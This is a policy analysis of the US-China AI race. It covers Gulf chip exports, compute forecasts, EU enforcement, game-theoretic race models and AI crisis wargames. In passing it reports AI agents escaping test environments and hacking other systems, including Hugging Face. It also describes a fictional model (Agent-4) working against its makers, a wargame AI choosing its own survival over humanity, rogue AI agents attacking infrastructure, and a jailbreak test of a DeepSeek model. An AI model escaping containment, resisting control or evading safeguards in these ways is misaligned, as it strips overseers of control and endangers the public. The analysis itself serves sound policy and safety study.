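The chips were slow to arrive. The US government withdrew a Biden-era rule on the eve of Trump's visit that would have restricted chip sales to many countries, but older rules still required a license for each sale to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department approved 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors for G42 and Humain in November 2025, enough for a 100-megawatt data center in each country. That was a tenth of what Stargate UAE would need.

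The approval came with strict security and reporting requirements, and the department reportedly gave it only after pressing the UAE to keep its investment promises. American officials also worried about G42's reported ties to Huawei. The UAE had cut all its AI ties with China in 2023, according to a think tank report cited by DW.

On 14 July 2026 the US government lifted its chip controls on the UAE, putting the country in the same export category as long-standing NATO allies. G42 no longer has to meet the earlier security conditions when it buys chips, and the licenses' limits on Chinese customers' remote use of Emirati data centers have lapsed. Emirati officials reportedly promised that American investors would own most of G42, but Just Security found no new security commitments. It also noted that the UAE's national security adviser had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency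 company founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy. The rule does not extend the same treatment to Saudi Arabia, and a later administration could reverse it.

### What was running by late 2026

Little of the planned capacity was in use. Humain received some Blackwell chips in December 2025, and some Saudi government services reportedly run on them. G42 had received only a first batch, of unknown size, before the July rule.

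In late 2025, the head of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund expected the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE to be complete in the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, 2025). By June 2026, the target had moved to the end of the year (TradeArabia, *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). In mid-November, the first phase had not yet opened (IT Business Net, *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country*, 2026).

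After Iran attacked the Gulf and its armed forces named Stargate UAE as a target, the Emirati government began redesigning the campus as a network of smaller sites, some of them underground, according to a Reuters report summarized in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). Reuters could not establish whether the government had approved the new plan. Electricity is another difficulty, since the full campus could use a quarter as much power as the whole country does now, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

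The Gulf states will matter less by 2027 than the announcements suggest. Dean expects the world's AI data centers to need 62 gigawatts at the end of that year. The first phase of Stargate UAE would account for 0.3 percent of this, and the whole cluster for 1.6 percent.

The Gulf states also have influence as investors. Regional funds were reportedly discussing participation in a $20–30 billion financing round for OpenAI (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

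### Who controls American chips abroad

A data center's host and its owner control different things. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, explains that a host government can tax and inspect a data center, require local partners and decide where data must stay. The host government doesn't automatically control the models, and the site depends on foreign hardware and updates.

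In a crisis the host could cut off the electricity or seize the building, while the American operator could shut down its software and stop serving local customers. If the host also obtained the model's weights, it could keep running the model, though the model would soon be out of date. Just Security warns that the July rule may make weights in the UAE harder to protect, because the US government now has less legal authority and knows less about what happens there.

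Stargate UAE would count as Emirati if compute is counted by location, but as largely American if it is counted by use. Dean's figures for late 2024 show how much the method matters. Users outside the United States and China had 18 percent of the world's compute. Owners there had 9 percent, and Dean thought half of that served Chinese users. So about three-quarters of the compute these countries used belonged to American companies. Counting by owner makes these countries look weak, but counting by location overstates their strength, because American companies could withdraw their models and software.

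### A larger share for the rest of the world

*Europe 2031* expects other countries to have a much larger share of the world's compute than Dean does.

| Region | Dean: chips owned, end of 2027 | *Europe 2031*: data center capacity, 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 87% | Just under 70% |
| China | 8% (four big companies) | 15% |
| Europe | Included below | Just over 5% |
| Other countries | 5% | 11% |

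*Europe 2031*'s compute forecast starts from a list of known and announced projects. European capacity rises from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031, more than a third of it in France. Europe's share peaks at 8 percent in 2028 and then falls as other regions build faster. World capacity grows from about 30 gigawatts to 370, but growth slows because ASML can make only a limited number of machines.

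The 11 percent for other countries is less certain. It amounts to about 41 gigawatts, but the large projects the forecast lists in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil total only 24. The other 17 would have to come from smaller data centers or projects not yet announced, and some of the announced projects may never open.

The two forecasts can both be right, because they cover different years and count data centers differently. A Microsoft data center in France counts as American in Dean's forecast and European in *Europe 2031*. Dean also expects the richest AI companies to outbid everyone else for chips, while *Europe 2031* assumes that the announced projects will mostly go ahead wherever they are.

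In another version of the forecast, Europe tries much harder and reaches 15 percent by 2031, with most of the gain coming out of America's share. Even if Europe had decided on this in 2026, most of the extra capacity would open in 2030 or 2031, too late to affect the events of *AI 2027*.

### Carnegie's coalition of democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to build AI infrastructure together. They argue that slow permits, crowded power grids and local opposition prevent the United States from building enough alone, and that it shouldn't rely on Gulf autocracies for the rest. These countries would speed up approval of each other's investments, secure materials such as critical minerals, do joint research on AI safety and security, and agree on rules for reporting AI incidents.

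The proposal is based on a financial model of a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries. A one-year delay costs an American site about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value, which is more than doubling its electricity price would cost. The paper therefore recommends faster permits and grid connections over subsidies. The UAE ranks first because a data center there takes about 22 months to go from approval to operation, compared with 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. A long war would drop the UAE to sixth.

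Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare the influence of a group of countries that host data centers to that of the oil exporters in OPEC. They argue that even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could matter if the host countries could credibly threaten to take it offline. The comparison is weaker when American companies own the chips, because those companies could move urgent work to data centers in the United States. Carrying out the threat would also lose the hosts business and might lose them access to the best models.

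As proposed, the coalition would mostly strengthen the American side of the race. It is meant to keep democracies ahead of authoritarian countries, and it doesn't give the allies a vote on what American developers do. It would also come late for a 2027 scenario, since a German data center approved in December 2026 would typically open in June 2030.

### European law as a test

The European Union has little compute but a large market. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web.

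The first serious test may come soon. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers thought a research exemption excluded such tests from the law.

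That dispute matters for *AI 2027*, where the dangerous models stay inside the company. If the exemption covers internal testing, the EU, like the UK government in the story, would have no rights until the company released a model. If it doesn't, European officials could learn about a model like Agent-4 months before a whistleblower told a newspaper.

Fines alone would not stop a leading developer. Dean expects the leading company to earn $140 billion in 2027 and spend $100 billion on compute, so the maximum fine would be $4.2 billion, about 4 percent of its compute bill. Losing the European market would hurt more, but a company that thought it was months from superintelligence might accept the loss, especially if its own government told it to keep going. The Commission's power to demand information is therefore probably more useful than its power to fine the company or bar it from the market.

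### The case for two players

The best defense of the two-player model is that only the United States and China have developers near the frontier. A country can own chips, make memory or pass laws and still be unable to build a leading model. If owners outside the two countries pooled their 5 percent of the world's chips in 2027, they would have half as much compute as DeepCent and a quarter as much as OpenBrain. They would also have to agree on one project and find researchers for it. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, all of Europe's major known AI data centers together seem to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic.

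Chatham House argues that military spending, the wish for technological independence and a possible fall in the value of AI companies could open the AI race to more countries. Ukraine, for example, has turned wartime experience with drones into expertise that the US military and Gulf states have sought. But Chatham House leaves AGI out of its analysis. It shows that middle powers can build useful military AI, which is much easier than catching up with the leading general models.

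The two-player model is a reasonable forecast of who will reach AGI first, but it is less convincing about who can affect the race. A country without a leading model can still supply chips to one side, refuse them to the other or reveal a secret.

### Whether other countries would change the endings

If AI develops as quickly as *AI 2027* describes, other countries would probably change the details of the scenario more than its endings. New data centers take two years or more to build, and an embargo on chipmaking machines or memory would affect future chips but not the millions the leading company already has.

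A country that hosts data centers could affect the race sooner by renting chips to China. Renting a gigawatt of capacity in the Gulf would add about 70 percent to the compute that Chinese companies are expected to own at the end of 2026. This would help China catch up, but the race would still be between China and the United States. American companies also have first claim on much of the early Emirati capacity.

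Other governments would have their best chance of changing either ending before the Oversight Committee votes in October 2027. The committee splits 6–4 in both endings, so two members switching sides would reverse either decision. If the allies had known about OpenBrain's models in May, they would have had five months to press for a pause, and the Netherlands and South Korea could have offered to limit supplies to any country that broke it. The allies might still have kept quiet for fear of helping China or losing American protection.

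Slower progress would give other countries more influence. If AGI arrives in the 2030s, the Gulf and European data centers could be running, and several years of restricted chip supplies would seriously weaken either side. An American president who wanted to stay ahead would then need the allies' cooperation more than the president in *AI 2027* does.

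## The reasoning that drives the race endings

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety researchers ask the Oversight Committee in October 2027 to stop using Agent-4. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence against the model is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests extra safety training and closer monitoring, which would let the company continue at almost full speed.

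The case for continuing rests on five premises, and the two endings treat them differently.

| Premise | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| A small lead in AI becomes a decisive advantage | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| China is close behind | Still true, though its lag grows to three months | The president pools American compute to restore the lead |
| China will not stop | False by November, when China asks for a pause | China considers war but later negotiates |
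| The two countries cannot reach and check an agreement in time | Never tested, because the president declines to negotiate | Their AIs negotiate a treaty in July 2028 |
| Losing to China is worse than the risk of losing control of the AI | The committee accepts this, and quick fixes make the risk look small | The committee rejects this and slows down |

The slowdown ending starts with a different judgment about the danger from Agent-4. In the race ending, the belief that China won't stop proves wrong within weeks of the vote. China's leader fears an American-backed regime change, and Chinese safety researchers have convinced him that AI could escape human control. When he offers concessions, OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" The committee had reason to doubt that China wouldn't stop even before it voted, because Chinese diplomats had raised arms control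 in August.

The first four premises are about facts, and slowing down hands China the future only if all four are true. A committee member who thought each was 80 percent likely, and treated them as independent, should put the chance that all four are true at 41 percent. That could still justify racing if the risk of losing control were much smaller.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example of how a country could decide to race despite the danger. In the example, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers that outcome as bad as losing control, so it builds the superintelligence. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence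 below 10 percent would reverse the decision.

The choice looks different when both countries can respond to each other. Suppose a country scores 100 for winning the race safely, 0 if its rival wins safely, 50 if both stop, and −100 if anyone loses control of the AI. A country that races alone always finishes first, and if both race, each has an even chance of finishing first. The table gives one country's average score for two levels of risk.

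| What the countries do | Score if racing carries a 10% risk of losing control | Score if the risk is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 50 | 50 |
| It races and the rival stops | 80 | 40 |
| It stops and the rival races | −10 | −30 |
| Both race | 35 | 5 |

At a 10 percent risk, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. At 30 percent, it is a stag hunt, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. Each country then prefers to stop if it is sure its rival will stop, but it still races if it expects the rival to race.

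The change comes at a risk of 25 percent, where racing alone and stopping together both score 50. This threshold depends on how bad losing control would be. If losing control were no worse than a rival's victory, the threshold would be 50 percent. If it scored −900, because it might mean human extinction, the threshold would be 5 percent. Two people who agree about the risk can therefore disagree about which game the countries are playing if they score loss of control differently.

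A stag hunt can still end in a race if neither country trusts the other. At a 30 percent risk, a country should stop only if it is at least 78 percent sure that its rival will. At a 50 percent risk, 33 percent is enough. Katzke and Futerman argue that checks on an agreement could be far from perfect, because stopping together is so much better than racing. In their example, stopping together scores 10 for each country, racing together scores 1, and a country that races alone gets 2 while the other gets 0. With those scores, a country needs to be only 11 percent sure that its rival will stop, but the scores are illustrations rather than estimates.

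The two countries may also disagree about the risk. If Washington puts it at 10 percent and Beijing at 30 percent, Washington races regardless of what Beijing does, and Beijing races in response. This resembles the race ending, where the Chinese leader is frightened and the American leaders think they have fixed the problem.

### The original race models

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the first formal model of such a race. Each team has a level of skill at building AI and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest skill after subtracting its precautions. The chance of disaster depends on how many precautions the winner took.

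Suppose the largest possible difference in skill helps a team in the race as much as dropping every precaution, and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself, a race between two teams ends in disaster 50 percent of the time, and a race among five teams does so 80 percent of the time. If the teams dislike a rival's success only half as much, the risk with two teams falls to zero.

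The risk of disaster in this race rises from 50 to 67 percent when the two hostile teams know their own skill, or everyone's, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has more reason to cut corners on safety. By contrast, in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps thinks a faster and more open race might be more stable, because countries are most likely to misjudge each other during a long, uncertain period before AGI. Openness could therefore reduce the risk of war while increasing the temptation to skip safety work.

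Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let losing control be much worse than losing the race. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, their formulas give three results:

- Both countries race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good.
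- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt.
- Above 8.9 times, each would stop even if the other raced.

When the countries are unequal, the leading one can stop racing sooner than the one behind. If the leading country has an 88 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice, it stops by itself at about 1.4 times, while the country behind keeps racing until 3.6 times. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, China is behind and is the one that wants to stop. One reason for the difference is that in the model, a pause doesn't change either country's chance of eventually winning, whereas the Chinese leader wants a treaty that also saves his government from defeat.

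Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognize the danger, which would make a mutual pause more likely. Much of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024, including the first AI safety summit and Biden's since-revoked executive order. Their model also has each country choose only once, while real governments could pause for a month, watch each other and decide again.

### Whether a small lead is decisive

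In an analysis for the research group Convergence Analysis, posted on the forum LessWrong, Mateusz separates four claims that supporters of a race often combine:

- AI could in principle let one superpower dominate the world.
- It would be good for the United States to have that power.
- The United States could get it soon enough to justify the effort.
- Racing is still the best choice after rivals have reacted.

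Someone can accept that such an AI is possible and still reject the rest of the argument. Mateusz especially doubts that the United States could build it in time. The United States failed to impose its will in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far stronger, and China is much more powerful than any of those opponents. These wars are better evidence about governing a hostile country than about disarming one, but a lasting victory over China might require both.

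If neither country can gain a decisive advantage, a race could leave them in a new cold war with more dangerous weapons. Mateusz mentions the risk of proxy wars and of accidents with AI in control of nuclear forces. The outcome if both countries raced would then be worse than the simple payoff table suggests, because even the winner would gain no decisive advantage.

The political scientist James Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that AGI won't end nuclear deterrence. An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of its opponent's nuclear weapons at once, without testing the plan under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep their controls off any network. So even a country made much richer by AGI could not safely invade a nuclear power. Fearon worries more that AGI will help small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

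In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe a technology can do. A government might race or attack because it wrongly expects its rival's AI to disarm it. The belief in a decisive advantage can therefore drive the events in *AI 2027* even if it is false.

Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, thinks AI will take much longer to change the balance of power. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and its main effects were in communications, transport and logistics rather than in spectacular weapons. Anthropic claims that a government could put a new AI capability into military use within weeks. Ding replies that this claim relies on the example of drones in Ukraine, where he thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI. He also describes an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built software without writing any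 code, but for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work. Reorganizing an army or an economy would be much harder.

One of Ding's readers objected that he barely considers the possibility of AI rapidly improving itself. The criticism is fair, because electricity could not help reorganize the factories that used it, as AI might. Ding's argument is also weaker for hacking, which needs few new factories or troops. Anthropic reports that with its Mythos Preview model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. A small lead could therefore matter quickly in software but take years to affect a war over territory.

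The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that there is no race to win, because military AI has no finish line comparable to landing on the Moon. The leader's discoveries also help its competitors. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it revealed little about how the model worked. But competitors could see that the approach succeeded, which showed them where to look, and DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later.

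Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that countries have kept some technological leads for decades, such as in advanced chipmaking machines and stealth aircraft. These leads depend on factories and practical experience that are hard to copy. Anthropic thinks a lead in AI could last in a similar way, because a developer with more chips finds better methods sooner and its AI can then help build the next generation. Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line, but it expects an early advantage to grow.

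The argument about leaks is also weaker for a company like OpenBrain, which doesn't release its best models.

### A close rival that will not stop

American officials often state the race argument as if China's intentions were already clear. The 2025 AI Action Plan is titled "Winning the Race" and sets dominance as its main goal. Vice President Vance, who has read *AI 2027* according to Axios, worries that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." The Democratic Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has warned that falling behind China on AI would mean falling behind in everything else. These quotations, which Arbel and Tokson collected, show how widely American politicians accept the idea of a race, but they are not evidence that China will refuse to stop. China's leaders have shown little sign of making AGI their overriding goal.

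If such language leads China to speed up, the United States can cite that reaction as proof that it was right. In the stag hunt, each country then becomes less confident that the other would stop, even if neither wanted to race at first.

Anthropic argues for widening the lead over a close rival. With a rival close behind, it says, companies would rush out products and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It argues that a large lead would give democracies time to set rules and make China more willing to cooperate on safety.

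Ding doubts that a larger lead is necessarily safer and cites Armstrong and colleagues, who found that adding teams sometimes reduces the danger. But that result is about the number of teams, not the size of the leader's advantage. In the same model, when all the teams know each other's skill, the leader takes more precautions as its lead grows, which supports Anthropic's view. Ding's stronger objection is that tighter chip controls could make China less willing to cooperate, especially if an agreement required chips to carry devices that let inspectors check how countries use the chips.

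A lead also makes a country safer only if its leaders are willing to give up some of it. In the race ending, the growing American lead would let the United States slow down, but it also gives the president a reason to keep going and makes China's offer of a deal look unnecessary.

### Talks with China

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but reached no joint agreement. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was useful but easy to accept, because neither country had to give up any research.

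The two governments kept talking under Trump. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* noted that Anthropic published its paper during Trump's visit to China in May 2026, while Congress was debating export controls. After meeting Xi again in November, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI. As of 5 December, no publicly known agreement limited the training of powerful models or allowed inspections. The talks show that the governments can discuss AI risks, but not that either would accept an enforceable pause.

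Western governments have also made slow progress among themselves. Brookings reports that leaders at the June 2026 summit of the G7, a group of rich democracies, met executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. The leaders' final texts didn't mention the G7's framework for companies to report on their AI work.

Checking compliance with an agreement may be as hard as reaching one. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in Kreps and colleagues' collection that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI can look the same and run in the same data centers, so inspectors gathering evidence might also see military and business secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading countries and companies form a cartel that requires military AI to use distinct hardware or other identifying features.

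Katzke and Futerman use earlier work by Vaynman and Volpe to reach a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence. A project to build it would need the largest data centers, which would distinguish it from most civilian AI, and the economy would not yet depend on it. They concede that this could change if developers learned to train such a system with fewer chips or across many small sites. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has already sold a smaller AGI model to the public by October 2027, and its research needs fewer huge training runs. These developments would make a superintelligence project harder to distinguish from civilian AI.

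People could also do much of the checking. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) propose giving auditors broad access to the major AI companies instead of waiting for technology that makes cheating impossible. Auditors could count chips and examine what researchers were doing. Both governments would have to let foreigners, or inspectors their rival trusted, into some of their most sensitive companies.

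In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would halt dangerous AI advances but let people keep using today's safe applications. The AI Futures Project's 2040 plan would slow research, make AI companies more open and spread power among more companies and countries.

The premise that there is no time for an agreement is most believable on the day of the committee's vote, because DeepCent is two months behind and negotiators would have to agree on inspections and start them within weeks. It was much weaker in August, when China first approached American diplomats, and weaker still in 2026, so governments can make it true by waiting.

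### Losing to China or losing control

According to Arbel and Tokson, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which is almost exactly the last premise. Hegseth was discussing the military's use of AI, where one system's failure might do limited damage. The same judgment is much harder to defend for a superintelligence that could defeat whole countries.

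Katzke and Futerman argue that the reasons for racing also make racing dangerous. An AI that could overcome China's military could overcome America's too if it escaped control. To give its owner a decisive advantage before others caught up, it would also have to improve very quickly, which would leave little time to test it. So the more confident someone is that a small lead would be decisive, the more seriously they should take the risk of losing control.

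Katzke and Futerman add that winning the race could damage the democracy that the United States was trying to protect. Whoever controlled the AI could dominate other Americans, as the Oversight Committee could in the slowdown ending. A race could also lead to war before anyone finishes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn violent.

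Anthropic thinks a Chinese victory would be especially bad, partly because AI could replace the many people dictators have always needed to watch and punish their opponents. Anthropic also points to weaker safety practices in China. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a government test using a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model obeyed 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

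The test results are better evidence about misuse than about loss of control. A model can refuse to help criminals and still work against its makers, as Agent-4 does. If Chinese developers are careless in other ways too, a Chinese superintelligence might escape control, in which case China's government would not win either. That risk makes it more important to stop China from building one, but it doesn't make an uncontrolled American one any safer.

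### Rivalry between American companies

OpenBrain wants to win "twin arms races", one against China and one against its American competitors. The race among American companies would continue even if China dropped out. Miles Brundage writes in Kreps and colleagues' collection that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security. When teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have no information about skill, adding more teams always makes a dangerous race worse, whatever country they are from.

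American companies can't easily use the danger of losing to a dictatorship to justify racing each other. But each can fear losing customers, investors and researchers, or think that its competitors are less careful. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. Fortune (2026) reported that no company could credibly slow down alone, and that the companies wanted neutral rules that applied to all of them at once.

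Anthropic did delay on its own four months later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait at least six weeks, until January, before starting the main training run for its next model. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Smaller-scale research continued.

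The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, published in December, that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or at most about 7 percent of the delay. An effect this small makes sense if other companies keep training and Anthropic continues many of its own experiments. The delay may still make Anthropic's next model safer, which the estimate doesn't measure.

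The decision shows that a leading company can slow down without a treaty or a law. But it only weakly tests the argument about China, because OpenAI and Google could continue. The best American companies were no more than about two months apart at the end of 2025, so a six-week delay could push Anthropic out of that group while hardly changing the American lead.

If every leading American company paused for six weeks, China could close at most about a quarter of a six-month gap. Congress could require such a pause without China's consent. By the time of the committee's vote in *AI 2027*, DeepCent is two months behind, so the same pause could erase about 70 percent of the American lead.

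## What crisis games and security specialists' reviews found

A crisis game tests what people do when they have poor information and little time, whereas a payoff table shows what leaders should do if they know the odds and have time to calculate. Players take the roles of governments, companies and sometimes the AI itself. A facilitator describes a crisis, the players decide how to respond, and the facilitator works out the results and describes what happens next.

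Intelligence Rising, which researchers mostly from Oxford and Cambridge have developed since 2018, is a good example because its designers have published how it works. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes a game for two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team divides its research effort among lines of AI development and chooses up to two other actions of any kind, such as spying or nationalizing a company. Teams decide at the same time and can keep their choices secret. The game tracks each team's budget and its military, cyber and "soft" power. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

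Games can show which choices come naturally under pressure and what people disagree about, but not how likely an event is, because the designers choose the crisis and the facilitator decides much of what follows. In a Paris session described in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator then announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. That was the moderator's judgment, so the session is not evidence that Beijing would react that way.

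*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) instead works out the most likely moves mathematically. This makes the assumptions easier to check but leaves out haste and confusion.

### The exercises behind *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has run its own exercise more than 30 times, according to its *About Us* page. Each game has 8 to 14 players and lasts four hours. Past players include researchers from the leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists. The scenario starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has already stolen the weights.

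In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes a game in which each half-hour round represented a few months. One player represented the whole AI safety community. Adler played the AI, and a roll of the dice decided its values. The AI would choose its own survival over the good of humanity if it could not have both.

Most of the games end with superintelligence. All of them include cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war. In some, the governments do so little that the leading company ends up with the power.

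These results depend heavily on the starting point. Suppose Taiwan was invaded in 6 of 30 games and the players behaved exactly as real leaders would. The risk of invasion would then be 20 percent, but only if a superhuman coder already existed and a theft had already occurred. Someone who gave that starting point a 10 percent chance would infer a 2 percent chance of an invasion by this route.

The exercises are also poor independent evidence for *AI 2027*, because the same people designed the games and wrote the scenario. They are more useful for finding moves those people had not thought of.

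The AI Futures Project chose April 2027 because it considered this the last point in the story that was close to a robust prediction. It thought major government intervention was unlikely before a company had automated research engineering. That assumption became less certain in 2026, when the Pentagon blacklisted a leading developer and the NSA reportedly objected to some new models. Real officials might therefore enter such a crisis with more influence than the players have.

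### Lessons from Intelligence Rising

The 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analyze took place between September 2020 and July 2024, before *AI 2027* existed. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events. Companies usually raced each other, telling governments that safety came first while often neglecting it internally. Players tended to form an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc often used force to stop the other from deploying its most advanced AI.

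These patterns resemble *AI 2027*, but two others do not. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time. Governments also made policy slowly and mostly in reaction to events, whereas in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the president takes most of five companies' compute within weeks of the committee's vote.

Taiwan came up often but rarely decided the outcome. Disrupted chip supplies slowed AI progress without stopping it, which fits the estimate that an invasion in August 2027 would have little effect on research that year.

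American companies and officials in the games often argued over autonomous weapons, as Anthropic and the Pentagon did in 2026. The players usually reached a deal on policy or resources, while the real dispute led to a blacklist and lawsuits.

The facilitators became much more worried about a war over AI as they ran more games. They also grew more willing to accept China "winning" the race if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate, but players found it hard to trust each other and often cheated.

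The evidence is weaker than one would expect from 43 games. The lessons are the impressions of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and write the paper. They completed a report form after only 17 of the games. The rules may also have encouraged some of the players' behavior. Cyber power is one of the few things the game tracks, which reminds players that they can use it, and formal victory conditions give teams a reason to race.

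### RAND's exercises for officials

RAND's "Day After" exercises simulate a meeting of the US president's senior security advisers. They last two hours and usually have 10 to 16 players. A crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future unfolds in two stages, and the players must recommend a response. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025 and described the goal as preparedness rather than prediction. RAND now reports hundreds of simulations on its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page.

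The scenario closest to *AI 2027* is Two Moonshots. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports the results of the six games RAND had run by then. Players first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has passed a threshold it considers AGI and asks for government support. The Chinese program in the scenario is far more ambitious than anything publicly known in 2026. It would spend more than three times as much in a year as China's draft plan for data centers.

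The players disagreed mainly because they held different beliefs about AGI. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American research or slow China's, while those who worried more about AI itself were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures.

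The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* splits along similar lines. The exercise supports the scenario's picture of a divided government, but it can't show which of the two endings is more likely.

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a huge cyberattack turns self-driving cars, drones and robots against people and kills 26 in Los Angeles. The players don't know who is responsible. A week later in the story, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report that the players' advice depended on whom they blamed:

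- If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to act before China could move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China.
- If an AI was acting on its own, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks.

The players thought it would be very hard to mobilize against China while cooperating closely with it. A government that mistakenly blamed China for an AI's attack could therefore start the war over Taiwan that *AI 2027* leaves out. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised.

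### How the players behaved

None of the three organizers published counts of how often players raced, stole or made agreements, so only a rough comparison is possible.

| Behavior | AI Futures Project | Intelligence Rising | RAND's Two Moonshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | Most games reach superintelligence | Usual, especially among companies | Players divided |
| Theft | Has already happened when the game starts | Among the most common events | Not part of the reported results |
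| State control | Ranges from strong to almost none | Nationalization easier in China; partnerships with companies easier in the US | Players discussed investment, looser energy rules and access to government data |
| Force | Cyberattacks always, invasion of Taiwan sometimes, world war in a few games | Often used by the losing bloc | Players weighed the risk of destabilizing relations with China |
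| Agreements | No general result reported | Hard to reach, with frequent cheating | Favored by players who worried most about safety |

The clearest common result is that people find it hard to leave the race once they believe a rival is close. Stealing a model also looks like a natural move, but players risk almost nothing by doing it, while a real intelligence service risks losing its spies and provoking retaliation. That may be why the Chinese agency in *AI 2027* waits for a better model to steal.

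### Who played, and who was missing

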